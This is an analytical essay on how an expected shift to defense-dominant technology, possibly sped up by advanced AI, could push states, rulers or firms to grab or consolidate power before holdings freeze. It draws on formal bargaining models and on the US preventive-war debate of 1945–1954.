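# Racing to Hold Power Before Defensive Technologies Mature

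## How strong defenses could freeze the distribution of power

Military technology can favor attackers or defenders, and scholars of international security call this the offense-defense balance. Many of them welcome a shift toward defense, because states that cannot conquer each other have less reason to fight. More recently, people who study the very long run have argued that if defenses become so strong that hardly anyone can take anything by force, and stay that strong, whoever holds territory, resources or office at that point may keep it for a very long time. Anyone who expects this has a reason to acquire more beforehand, so the transition to a peaceful world could set off a scramble for position, perhaps even a war.

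Defense dominance means that holding a position requires far fewer resources than taking it. A freeze is the point after which force can hardly change the distribution of power. The transitional window is the period before a freeze, when people expect it but can still take positions from one another.

### The balance and how to measure it

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) gave the classic definition of offensive and defensive advantage. The offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own, and the defense has the advantage when the reverse is true. Jervis divided this balance into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar a rival puts into forces that could attack, which mostly affects arms races. The second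 is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or wait to be attacked, which mostly affects crises.

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) expresses relative cost as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take a territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Suppose a country spends $10 billion guarding a province and its neighbor has $20 billion to spend on taking it. At a ratio of 1.5, the neighbor needs $15 billion and can take the province. At a ratio of 3, it needs $30 billion and cannot. At a ratio of 50, it needs $500 billion, and it hardly matters which country is richer. *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) uses similar numbers to explain why changes in relative strength frighten states more at some times than at others. If attackers need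 odds of 1.5 to 1, a state whose two-to-one lead becomes a two-to-one deficit goes from being able to conquer its rival to being open to conquest. If attackers need 3 to 1, neither state can conquer the other before or after the change. The distribution of power roughly freezes when the cost ratio becomes very large for everyone and stays there.

The ratio depends on more than weapons. Van Evera also counts geography, the popularity of governments and the behavior of allies, since a state with reliable allies is harder to conquer whatever weapons it owns. Cogan and Panda's *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* applies Glaser and Kaufmann's approach to Taiwan and concludes that drones can help the island's defense, but only if Taiwan buys them cheaply, keeps production going under pressure and adapts its doctrine. Jervis notes that no state can repel a large nuclear attack, but a victim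 whose own nuclear weapons survive can destroy the attacker in return, so attacking makes no sense. He treats this result as equivalent to defense dominance, even though the victim can't defend itself in the ordinary sense.

### Why scholars expect strong defenses to bring peace

Jervis starts from the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make its neighbors less safe, and they respond. The dilemma weakens when defense has the advantage. One side's extra arms then reduce the other's security only a little, so the other can restore it by adding fewer arms, and each further reaction is smaller until the arms race dies down. A state that fears attack prepares to defend itself instead of striking first, and several states can do this at once without alarming each other. Jervis writes that if the armies of 1914 had understood what trenches and machine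 guns would do, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory.

Van Evera lists ten ways in which easy conquest leads to war, and one of them, preventive attack, is directly relevant to an approaching freeze in the distribution of power. A state attacks preventively when it expects the balance of power to be worse for it later. Where defense dominates, a declining state has little reason to do this, because it can still defend itself after it has declined and the attack would probably fail anyway.

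*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that choose how much to arm and then decide whether to attack. States do best when defense has a large advantage, because a small arsenal is then enough to deter an attack. But their welfare is U-shaped, with its lowest point somewhere in the middle rather than at the offensive extreme. The model compares settled conditions, not transitions between them, but a world that began with a strong offensive advantage and moved toward defense would presumably have to pass through that low point.

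Scholars dispute how well the theory fits history. Van Evera tested it on Europe since 1789, among other cases. By his estimates, conquest was markedly easier in 1792–1815, 1856–71 and the 1930s to 1945 than in the years between and after. He finds that war correlated only loosely with the real balance between offense and defense, but closely with the balance leaders perceived. The two differed most in 1890–1918, when elites thought conquest was easy but it was very hard. Because he estimated the scores himself, hindsight may have biased them. In *Offense-defense theory* (2005), Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney ran a statistical test on counts of wars and militarized disputes across the international system. Their results cast doubt on the claim that shifts in the balance have an important effect on either.

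This dispute weakens the theory more than it weakens the worry about a freeze. The worry depends on the extreme case, where the ratio is so high that conquest is almost never worthwhile, and not on whether moderate shifts in the balance explain the wars of the past two centuries. In the extreme case, the prediction that borders will stop moving by force is true almost by definition.

### A peaceful end with a dangerous approach

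The usual argument compares a world where defense dominates with one where offense does. Much less of it addresses the years when offense still dominates but people expect defense to dominate later.

Jervis observes that an attacker that can quickly put up effective defenses may be able to keep what it took in an initial victory. In the First World War, Germany overran part of France at the outset and dug in. Its trenches then gave it the advantage of the defense even though it was on French soil, and Britain and France found it very hard to push its armies out.

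He notes, however, that strong defenses that take years of peacetime construction give an aggressor no direct help, because it cannot improvise them on ground it has just seized. So the danger of the approach depends partly on whether someone who grabs a position late in the transitional window can get it behind the new defenses in time.

Van Evera's reassurance about preventive war also has a limit. It works for a state that fears losing what it has, because the coming defenses will remove that fear. But a state that wants something a rival holds is sure to lose its chance to take it if it waits until those defenses arrive.

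### Why the next defensive advantage might last

None of this would matter much if defense dominance were always temporary, as it has been so far. Van Evera describes repeated reversals in European warfare. Fortresses and cavalry favored late medieval defenders until cannon broke the walls. New fortifications restored the defense in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, but revolutionary France's mass armies overcame them. Machine guns, barbed wire and railroads produced the deadlock of 1914–18, which motorized armor later ended. A ruler who expected the current advantage to be permanent would have been wrong each time, except possibly in the case of thermonuclear weapons.

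The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, that the pattern could stop. He disputes the common view that the effects of anything people do now will wash out over thousands of years. He grants that history has been in constant flux, but thinks it could still settle, as a roulette ball does. Conquest is one source of flux, and invention is another because it keeps giving attackers new tools. Invention could end at what he calls technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which a society has discovered essentially everything there is to discover. If defense dominates on the way to that point and still dominates when it arrives, no later invention will give attackers the advantage. The initial allocation of resources would then become "disproportionately important", because it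 could persist indefinitely. His leading example is star systems, which may be very hard to take from whoever settles them first.

This argument describes what could happen, and it has two weak points. First, mature technology may not favor defenders at all. Garfinkel and Dafoe offer one reason to think it would in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks on software flaws, growing investment helps the attacker while investment is low and helps the defender once it is high. But the models concern greater investment in known methods, not the development of new ones, and they do not cover every domain.

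The other weakness in MacAskill's claim is that some of the reversals in Van Evera's history had political causes. The mass army depended on a government popular enough to trust its own soldiers, and conquest became easier after 1856 largely because Britain and Russia lost interest in stopping it. Politics could therefore shift the balance again even if invention ended. MacAskill's claim is strongest where the defender's advantage comes from physical facts, such as distance, and weaker where that advantage depends on alliances or loyalty.

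The subject has practical importance because many of these mechanisms could arrive soon. MacAskill expects AGI, meaning AI that matches people at almost all intellectual work, to speed up technological progress so much that many of them would arrive in quick succession. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's summary of the essay, he puts the chance that this acceleration begins within ten years at over one in three.

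### Lock-in, and how short holds become long ones

A freeze, which concerns force, is narrower than lock-in. MacAskill takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterward, with far fewer outcomes still having more than a trivial probability.

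The definition does not require anything to stay the same. MacAskill gives the example of a contest between the United States and China to become the world's dominant power after superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The winner's system of government might change greatly over the following centuries, yet which country won could still determine much of the eventual outcome. Escape can also remain possible, since the people in charge might be able to change course but never want to. MacAskill admits that there is no sharp line between lock-in and a large, predictable dependence on what came before. After a freeze, owners who cannot lose their holdings by force may still trade them, give them away or change their minds about what to do with them, although the initial distribution would still influence the final one.

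Lock-in may also begin well before the defenses are complete. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. He imagines the leaders of a world government who can make it very likely that they stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, and use the 20 to secure another 40. Ten rounds would last 10,230 years. If each round carried a 5 percent risk of failure, the leaders would have about a 60 percent chance of lasting through all ten, but if the risk stayed at 5 percent they would certainly fall eventually. To have a chance of staying in power forever, they would need the risk to shrink quickly enough from round to round. If it started at 5 percent and halved each time, the chance of never falling would be around 90 percent.

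Entrenchment can grow in scope as well as duration. MacAskill's *Bootstrapping to viatopia* describes a group that at first only makes sure it stays in power and later begins to fix particular laws or values, without anyone having planned this from the start. This gives rivals less time to act, because the last good chance to stop a power from becoming permanent may come while its hold still looks temporary.

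In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to an earlier version of the argument, the economist Robin Hanson says that value lock-in would require a single power to take over and impose stable values everywhere forever. He thinks the only scenario that comes close is one in which an AI system improves itself explosively, which he finds unlikely. Even then, he says, Earth's civilization would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. His objection applies only partly to lock-in through defense dominance, which doesn't require a single ruler because many powers could each hold what they have. And the prospect of holding power for a billion years, or even a hundred, is enough to motivate a race.

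### Who might race, and for what

Strong defenses could entrench anyone who holds a position that others could take, including rulers and firms as well as states. A ruler could be protected from officers, rivals and crowds, and a firm could protect its lead, or its control of a critical technology, from competitors and sometimes from its own government. MacAskill says that the dominant military power of the future could be a country or a company, and he expects advanced technology to let leaders prevent internal rebellion unless somebody deliberately limits that ability. Some positions might become secure while others remain open to challenge. For example, a dictator might become impossible to remove from within while neighbors can still invade the country, or a country might be safe from invasion but still vulnerable to a coup by its own army.

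Before the freeze, any of these actors can seize what somebody else holds, as a state does when it annexes a province or a faction does when it mounts a coup. They can also consolidate what they already have by fortifying a border, purging an officer corps or buying up the supply of a scarce input. Consolidation is often milder, but it can still set off a seizure, because rivals see their chance to seize power shrinking as its holder becomes more secure.

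MacAskill himself gives reasons to expect consolidation. He thinks rapid change driven by AI would give people in power strong incentives to build tools for keeping it, such as widespread surveillance, and that much longer lifespans would increase the reward for staying in power. Most people who hold power can also readily justify keeping it, because someone worse might take over if they gave it up. He also argues that if star systems went to whoever reached them first, the groups that were strongest at that time could keep their advantage indefinitely.

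He does not say that people who foresee a freeze will therefore rush to take things from each other while they still can. That inference needs further premises. The actors have to expect the freeze, believe that the new defenses will protect what they seize beforehand, and think it is worth fighting for. A state content with its share could wait, unless it suspects that its neighbors are not content with theirs.

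## Why an approaching freeze can reward moving early

Suppose a challenger, such as a state, a general or a firm, holds a share s of a prize that yields 1 unit of value per period. It can make one attempt to take the whole prize. The attempt uses resources worth c and succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the challenger loses its own share too. In each later period, anyone who holds part of the prize has a chance λ (lambda) of losing it to somebody else. The challenger also cares less about later periods, so it values next period's yield at δ (delta) times this period's. In this model, a freeze is a fall in λ to nearly zero.

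A holding that yields 1 per period is worth 1 now, plus δ(1 − λ) for the next period, plus (δ(1 − λ))² for the period after, and so on, for a total of L = 1/(1 − δ(1 − λ)). The challenger has sL if it does nothing and an expected pL − c if it makes the attempt, so the attempt is worthwhile when (p − s)L is larger than c.

Suppose δ = 0.95, p = 0.5, s = 0.4 and c = 1, so the attempt costs one period's yield of the whole prize. With λ at 0.20, L is 4.2 and the expected gain is 0.42, less than the cost. If λ is about to fall to 0.01, L is 16.8 and the expected gain is 1.68, more than the cost. The gain is larger only because whatever the challenger wins will last longer; its strength and the cost of the attempt are unchanged. With these numbers, the expected gain exceeds the cost once λ drops below about 5 percent.

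If s is 0.5 instead of 0.4, the gain is zero however small λ becomes. So an approaching freeze makes an attempt attractive only to actors whose power exceeds their share, such as a state whose borders were set when it was weaker, or a colonel who commands the capital's garrison but holds no office.

The result also depends on the model's assumption that the challenger incurs the cost c only once. If fighting instead permanently destroys a fraction d of the prize, the attempt is worthwhile when p(1 − d) is larger than s, regardless of L. With p = 0.5 and s = 0.4, the attempt would be worthwhile whenever fighting destroyed less than a fifth of the prize, whether or not a freeze was approaching. The incentive to race therefore comes from weighing a temporary cost against a lasting gain. A quick coup fits that description much better than a war that ruins the contested territory.

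The closest published model to this one comes from economics. In the formula for L, safety and patience appear only as the product δ(1 − λ), so making holdings safer has the same effect as making actors more patient. Social scientists usually expect patience to help cooperation, because people who will meet again can punish each other for cheating. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) argues that patience can encourage fighting instead when the sides cannot sign long-term contracts about their arms and winning brings a lasting advantage. The sides can settle each period, but each must keep paying for the forces that give it a say in the next settlement, and winning can end that expense. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) had already described war as a bid for permanent advantage that can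 make sense even when neither side misjudges the other.

McBride and Skaperdas also ran a laboratory experiment in which people chose between a certain payoff from settling and a gamble on conflict. Subjects chose conflict more often when the game was more likely to continue. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* tested a different model, in which one player's bargaining strength changes over time. Costly breakdowns in bargaining were also more common there when play was more likely to continue, especially once subjects had some experience. These experiments support the direction of the effect but are weak evidence of its size among governments, because laboratory subjects risk small sums of money rather than death or prison.

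### Early or late

The model so far explains why a challenger might move before a freeze, but not how long before. If everyone knows the date, a challenger has good reason to wait until the last moment, because until the freeze arrives it must hold the prize at the old 20 percent risk of loss per period. If it takes the prize five periods early, its chance of still having it at the freeze is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 0.33. In the example above, the expected gain is 1.68 for an attempt at the very end, 1.38 one period earlier, 1.15 two periods earlier and 0.97 three periods earlier, which no longer covers the cost. A known date should therefore bunch attempts near the end, as with the last-minute offensives that often precede a ceasefire. But defenders also know the date, so a challenger that expects them to be on full alert in the final days has some reason to move a little sooner.

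When the date of a freeze is uncertain, a challenger can do better by moving at once. Suppose the challenger holds 0.3 of the prize and is still building up its forces, so its chance of success will rise from 0.50 now to 0.55 next period. Suppose it can also strongly defend whatever it seizes right away, so the prize is worth 16.8 in either period. Acting now brings a net gain of 2.36. Acting next period would bring 3.04 after discounting, but only if the freeze has not arrived by then. The two options are equal if the chance that it will have arrived is about 22 percent. If the chance is 30 percent, waiting is worth only 2.13 and the challenger should act now. If it is 10 percent, waiting is worth 2.74 and the challenger should wait.

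That result reverses if the challenger would have to hold its prize through one more period at the old 20 percent risk. Waiting is then the better choice, even when the window has a 30 percent chance of closing. So uncertainty about the date gives a challenger the most reason to hurry when it can secure its gains quickly.

In the example, the challenger's decision flips when its estimate moves from 10 to 30 percent, and a rumor or an intelligence report could cause that shift without any change in the technology. In his 2018 teaching notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Van Evera calls such windows of opportunity and vulnerability "common in perception, rare in reality". He quotes Bismarck's remark that preventive war usually amounts to committing suicide from fear of death. He also says that once leaders believe in a window, attacking now looks better than attacking later. Promises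 by the side that is gaining strength lose their value, because it will be able to break them. Leaders also cut diplomacy short, which can leave no time for one side to warn the other how seriously it takes a matter. His examples of shortened negotiations include the Soviet Union's with Finland in 1939 and those of the European powers in 1914, when Germany misjudged Britain.

### Fear of being attacked first

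So far, the model's only motive for attacking is opportunity. An actor whose share already matches its power lacks that motive, but it might still attack out of fear of a rival. Suppose two equally strong neighbors each hold half of the prize. If one strikes while the other waits, the attacker wins with probability 0.55. If both strike at once, each has an even chance of winning. Any fight reduces each side's payoff by 1. The table shows the expected payoffs for one of them.

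| Chance of later loss (λ) | Own choice | If the neighbor waits | If the neighbor strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Wait | 2.08 | 0.88 |
| 0.20 | Strike | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| 0.01 | Wait | 8.40 | 6.56 |
| 0.01 | Strike | 8.24 | 7.40 |

At either value of λ, each neighbor does best to wait if the other waits and to strike if the other strikes, but an approaching freeze lowers the level of suspicion needed to start a war. While λ is 0.20, a neighbor should strike only if it puts the chance that the other is about to attack above 79 percent. Just before a freeze that would cut λ to 0.01, the threshold is 16 percent. It falls because a neighbor that comes second in a fight now loses something that would otherwise have lasted, and the losses from fighting are small by comparison.

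If striking first gave odds of 0.60 instead of 0.55, each side would do better to attack near the freeze, whatever it expected of the other. Striking a neighbor that waits would bring 9.08, against 8.40 for leaving it alone. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, compares the two sides to gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can promise not to. Repeated meetings do not help, because a dead man cannot retaliate. Fearon shows that no peaceful division is stable once the gap between the odds of striking first and striking second exceeds the two sides' combined costs, measured as a share of the prize. In the example, the gap of 20 percentage points is smaller than the combined cost of 2 units when the prize is worth 4.2 (48 percent), but larger when the prize is worth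 16.8 (12 percent).

Fearon doubts that this mechanism often causes wars on its own. Europe's leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but he does not find them reasoning this way, and they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks two governments should be able to talk their way out of a situation where each would attack only because it expects the other to. Van Evera similarly says that the spiral in which each side fears the other's fear has almost never happened, perhaps because states seldom see themselves as threatening and so don't expect others to be afraid of them.

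The argument from years of peace is weaker near a freeze, because the stakes can rise sharply while the weapons stay the same. The other objections still apply, and among states this motive is probably the weakest on its own. Fearon himself thinks first-strike advantages mostly aggravate other causes of war by shrinking the range of settlements that both sides would keep.

### When only one side gets the defenses

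Everything above assumes that the freeze protects everyone at the same time. Defenses may instead reach one side first, which creates a different fear. Call the two equal neighbors North and South, and suppose that North will soon be protected while South will not. If North then attacks and fails, it keeps its own half, because South cannot take it. Although North's aims have not changed, its expected gain from an attempt rises from (p − s)L, which is zero for equal neighbors, to p(1 − s)L, or 0.5 × 0.5 × 16.8 = 4.2, more than four times the cost.

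South can work out its prospects beforehand. A freeze that protected both sides would leave it with 8.4. If the freeze protects only North and North then attacks, South can expect 3.2, which is an even chance of keeping its half minus the cost of fighting. If South attacks now, while North is still exposed, it can expect 7.4. So South attacks, although it wants nothing North has and would have been happy with a shared freeze. A missile shield that made it safer for its owner to strike first could also lead a rival to attack early.

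Even if North never attacked, it could demand concession after concession until South was barely better off than if it fought, and South would give in. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but controlling so much oil would have given it a great deal of leverage.

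Historians disagree about how much such fears explain. Fearon cites A. J. P. Taylor's judgment that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but also Jack Levy's view that preventive concerns are rarely enough to cause a war by themselves. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, applies Fearon's theory to the years before one state develops superintelligence. It argues that the inability to make binding agreements significantly increases the risk of war in that period.

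Who gets the defenses, and in what order, matters as much as how strong they are. If all sides get them together, the freeze threatens only states that hold more than they could defend in the meantime, but if one side gets them alone or first, even a state content with what it has gains a reason to attack.

### Why the sides may not settle

War wastes resources, so both sides should prefer some settlement to fighting. For Fearon, the central puzzle about war is why they fight anyway. In the first example, the challenger held 0.4 of the prize and would attack as the freeze approached, but both sides would gain from a deal. The challenger would be content with a share of p − c/L, which is 0.44. The holder could give up 0.04 of the prize and keep 0.56, worth 9.4, whereas fighting would leave it with 7.4 on average if it also bore a cost of 1.

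Fearon finds two general reasons why rational governments might still fight. They may have private knowledge of their own strength or determination and a motive to exaggerate it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which one side will later have the power and motive to break the deal. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, describes the second case. A rising state would like to guarantee that it won't exploit its future strength, and its declining rival would like to accept, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once the balance of power shifts. In 1914, Fearon says, Russia might have wished to promise Austria and Germany that it would not push too hard in the Balkans after its army had grown. Nobody could have enforced that promise, so it was not worth proposing.

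Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, turns this into a general condition. Two sides are dividing a stream of benefits with total value B. At time t, each can secure a certain amount by fighting, M₁(t) for side 1 and M₂(t) for side 2, and side 1 is growing stronger. Bargaining breaks down when

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side is how much more side 1 can secure for itself after one period. The right side is what the two sides together save by not fighting. To keep the peace, side 1 can offer everything it has today, plus whatever part of the future it will not be able to secure tomorrow. It cannot credibly offer more, because it would take back anything extra tomorrow. If the offer is worth less than what side 2 can secure by fighting now, side 2 fights.

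This condition can be applied to the holder and the challenger from the first example, with the holder as side 1. Before the freeze, each can secure 7.4 by fighting, out of a total of 16.8, so peace saves 2.0. After the freeze, the holder can secure its 0.6 of the prize without fighting. That is worth 10.1, or 9.5 after discounting for time and the remaining risk. The amount the holder can secure therefore grows by 2.1, slightly more than the 2.0 that peace saves. Even if the holder gave up the entire current period's yield, the challenger would do slightly better by attacking. If the challenger's share were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the growth would be 3.7 and the bargain would fail by a wide margin.

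Powell shows that one condition covers several kinds of conflict that scholars had treated separately. A preventive war follows from a shift in strength between states. A preemptive war does too, in a sense, because a state that chooses to talk instead of striking first gives its rival the chance to strike first. A similar logic applies inside a country, where a ruling faction may prefer war to a good settlement if victory would make it more likely to stay in office. In each case the shift has to be large and fast, because a side that gains strength slowly can compensate its rival gradually. In Powell's version of the preventive-war model, fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, and for very patient states the probability of victory must shift by more than d/(1 − d). If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, that is 25 percentage points. Few ordinary changes in military strength are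 that large within a few years, but a freeze that cut an attacker's chance of victory from 50 percent to almost zero would exceed this threshold.

In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that this account is incomplete because it does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem that caused the war. An approaching freeze provides part of an answer. If the challenger wins before the freeze, the new defenses protect its gains and it no longer needs anyone's promise. If the war continues past the freeze, the fighting has not solved the commitment problem, and the two sides may be stuck wherever their armies stand.

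### Would the freeze enforce the deal?

In the calculation above, the holder paid the challenger out of its yield and kept its 0.6 of the prize. A good objection is that the holder could instead transfer part of the prize itself before the freeze, for example by moving a border. The new defenses would protect the new border as well as they would have protected the old one, so the deal would hold without the challenger having to trust anybody.

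Fearon's 1995 article supports part of this reply. He writes that the commitment problem may weaken if states can reliably transfer the sources of power. He interprets the old European practice of compensation this way. When one state gained territory, it sometimes let others make matching gains, which reduced their reason to attack it. But many concessions are only promises, such as a promise of restraint, a share of future revenue, or an amnesty for a general who gives up a coup. After the freeze, the side that made such a promise can break it more safely than before.

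A transfer can also fail because it changes the odds of the next fight. Before the Winter War of 1939, Stalin wanted some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad. Finland refused to cede them, largely because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. Powell, building on another of Fearon's models, explains that a series of small concessions can keep the peace as long as each one changes the balance only a little. Giving up a place such as a mountain pass or a river line is more dangerous because even a small transfer there changes the balance a lot at once. Just before a freeze, a side that gives up such a place has to worry that the other could use it to attack in the time that remains.

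Even when a deal would enforce itself, the two sides still have to agree on its terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that the longer an agreement will last, the harder it may be to reach. Scholars had mostly thought of cooperation as a problem of cheating, which is easier to prevent when states expect to deal with each other for a long time. Fearon adds an earlier stage in which two states must choose between two possible deals. Both states would rather have either deal than none, but they prefer different ones, and each can hold out, hoping the other will concede first. Neither gets the benefits of cooperation while they hold out, but if the deal will last a long time, getting the better version is worth a long wait.

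In this model, the average delay, when the sides do not settle at once, is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x and y are what one state would receive each year under its preferred deal and under the other one, c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly costs of having no deal, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and r is 10 percent a year. The average delay is one year, and the states agree within a year about 63 percent of the time. If r is 1 percent instead, the same formula gives an average delay of ten years. Now suppose that the window for an attack closes in three years. The more impatient states would have about a 95 percent chance of agreeing before then, and the more patient ones about 26 percent. A freeze works in the same direction as patience, since it makes whatever the two sides agree on last longer.

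The formula probably overstates the problem. It describes the least efficient outcome of the game, and in other outcomes one side may concede immediately. It also allows only two possible deals, whereas real negotiators can usually split the difference. When bargainers can make any offer and fully know each other's position, theory predicts they will typically agree at once. Fearon says theory gives no clear answer when they lack that knowledge. He points to many case studies in which governments found it at least as hard to settle who would back down as to prevent cheating. But he notes that this record is biased, because states tend to negotiate seriously only where they already think they can enforce an agreement, which makes cheating look less important in the negotiations scholars observe.

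A delay in Fearon's model is a costly standoff, not a war. Before a freeze, delay is dangerous because time favors the holder. Once the window has closed, the challenger can no longer threaten anything and the holder need not concede anything, so the holder has reason to prolong the talks. The challenger can see this and has reason to set an ultimatum. In his article on offense and defense, Van Evera adds that states bargain harder and make fewer agreements while conquest is easy, because a small gain by one side then threatens the other more. That difficulty lasts throughout the transitional window, when an agreement would be most useful. The reply therefore works best when the transfers are easy to divide and do not change the odds of a fight, and when the two sides begin to discuss them well before the window closes.

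### What the model leaves out

The challenger in the model cares only about its average payoff. Most people, and probably most governments, would rather keep a certain share than risk it for a chance at everything. If the value of a holding rises with the square root of its size, a safe share of 0.4 is worth 0.63 of the whole prize. A challenger with a 50% chance of winning would then never try, however long its winnings would last. The incentive to move early is therefore stronger for actors who have little to lose or who expect to lose what they have anyway.

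The model also assumes that a conquest is as safe as the challenger's existing holdings. But a conquered population may resist, and outsiders who tolerated the old borders may unite against whoever changed them. Suppose the freeze cuts the risk to 1 percent for existing holdings but only to 5 percent for new conquests. An even chance at the whole prize is then worth 5.1 before costs, compared with 6.7 for a safe share of 0.4, so the attempt is no longer worthwhile. Conquest could instead make the challenger's holdings safer if it removed the only rival able to take anything back.

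Guarding a holding costs nothing in the model, but in practice it can be very expensive. Powell describes a separate route to war in which a state attacks because it can't bear the cost of deterring its rival forever. He cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that this expense, if it continued indefinitely, might drive the United States either to war against the Soviet Union or into "some form of dictatorial government". Cheap and strong defenses would relieve both sides of that burden, so a state has a reason to be patient if it expects them soon. The prospect of such defenses also weakens the mechanism that McBride and Skaperdas describe, in which part of the reward for winning is no longer paying to stay armed.

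Finally, the challenger in the examples is certain that the freeze is coming. If it instead thinks that λ will either fall to 0.01 or stay at 0.20, the attempt in the first example is worth making only if it puts the chance of a freeze above about 46 percent. If it makes the attempt and no freeze comes, the attempt will not have been worthwhile, because the challenger will have a one-in-five chance each period of losing any power it won.

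## Nuclear monopoly: attacking before a rival can retaliate

For four years after August 1945, the United States was the only state with nuclear weapons. Its officials expected the Soviet Union to build them too, and knew that attacking it would then become far more dangerous. Some of them wanted to act before that happened.

### Why an unfinished arsenal invites attack

A second-strike force is a set of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. It gives its owner the protection that Jervis treated as equivalent to defense dominance. In the model, it raises the cost of an attempt, c, so high that the chance of success hardly matters.

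The protection a nuclear arsenal provides depends on how many of its weapons would survive an attack. Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of a rival's weapons, independently of the others. If the rival has 10 weapons, the attacker has a 60 percent chance of destroying them all. If the rival has 100, the chance is 0.6 percent, and on average five survive. A state can therefore remain exposed for years after its first nuclear test, until it has enough weapons in enough places, and for longer if the attacker can shoot down some of the surviving weapons. The attacker also has to know where every weapon is, because the rival could retaliate with even one bomb kept at an unknown site.

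A state with a nuclear monopoly can defeat its rival outright or force a settlement on it before the rival can retaliate in kind. It can also bomb only the rival's nuclear program, which prolongs the monopoly without defeating the rival. American officers in the 1940s mostly discussed war with the Soviet Union. Most later proposals, including those against China and Iran, were to attack nuclear facilities.

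### The American debate, 1945–1954

A "wasting asset" is an advantage that shrinks while its owner waits. The historian Marc Trachtenberg used the phrase in the title of an article on American strategy from 1949 to 1954.

Air force officers had another reason to favor striking early. According to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000), they believed that no defense could stop a fleet of bombers and that the best protection was therefore to destroy the bombers and their bases first. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College from 1947, taught that such an attack would be defensive. He had already argued, in an official survey of the bombing of Japan, that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended to destroy America. In a 1950 interview he recommended preventive war against the Soviet Union, and the air force chief of staff removed him from his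 post.

Others shared Anderson's view. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should do whatever peace required, even "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". A board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini concluded that the United States must be ready to take the offensive before an enemy could do it significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, marked the relevant paragraphs of the report for President Truman to consider and told him that the decision was political and therefore his. Preventive war never became official policy.

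U.S. war plans from the years of the nuclear monopoly give little reason to think that attacking first would have worked. From 1946 onward, planners wanted to open any war with an atomic air offensive against Soviet industry, including oil, tank and ball-bearing plants. But the United States had few bombs, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*, the early ones weighed around 10,000 pounds, so only large bombers could carry them. The Harmon Report, a 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of the country's industry. It also predicted that the attacks would not break the public's will, and might instead unite the population and strengthen its will to fight.

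Planners believed the Soviet army could overrun much of Western Europe. That army gave Moscow a way to retaliate before it had an atomic bomb. Although it could not reach American cities, it could take the region most important to American strategy outside the Western Hemisphere.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The following April, the National Security Council's strategy review NSC-68, *A Report to the President* (1950), considered preventive war as one of four options and rejected it. It argued that an atomic attack could do great damage but would not make Moscow surrender, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Eurasia. It also argued that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive", and that it would make a satisfactory postwar order harder to build. Time's *Background For War*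 also objected on military grounds, calling preventive war in 1950 "military nonsense" whether or not it was immoral. But it set out a case for war in 1953, by which time the allies might have made Western Europe defensible.

During its nuclear monopoly, the United States had too few bombs to win quickly, and as its arsenal grew, the Soviet Union was building one too. The temptation to attack may therefore have been greatest a few years after the monopoly ended, when the United States could do much more damage than the Soviet Union could do in return.

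Proposals for preventive war continued. Drawing on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, Gilbert's *Preempt or Prevent* describes a 1953 committee under the retired general James Doolittle that recommended giving the Soviet Union two years to reach terms on nuclear weapons, and attacking if it did not. President Eisenhower rejected the idea, but a study for the Joint Chiefs raised it again in spring 1954. Historians generally agree that Eisenhower opposed preventive war, but he did not oppose every first use of force. In 1953 he told advisers that he would rather delete a paragraph that flatly prohibited aggressive military action against Soviet bloc territory.

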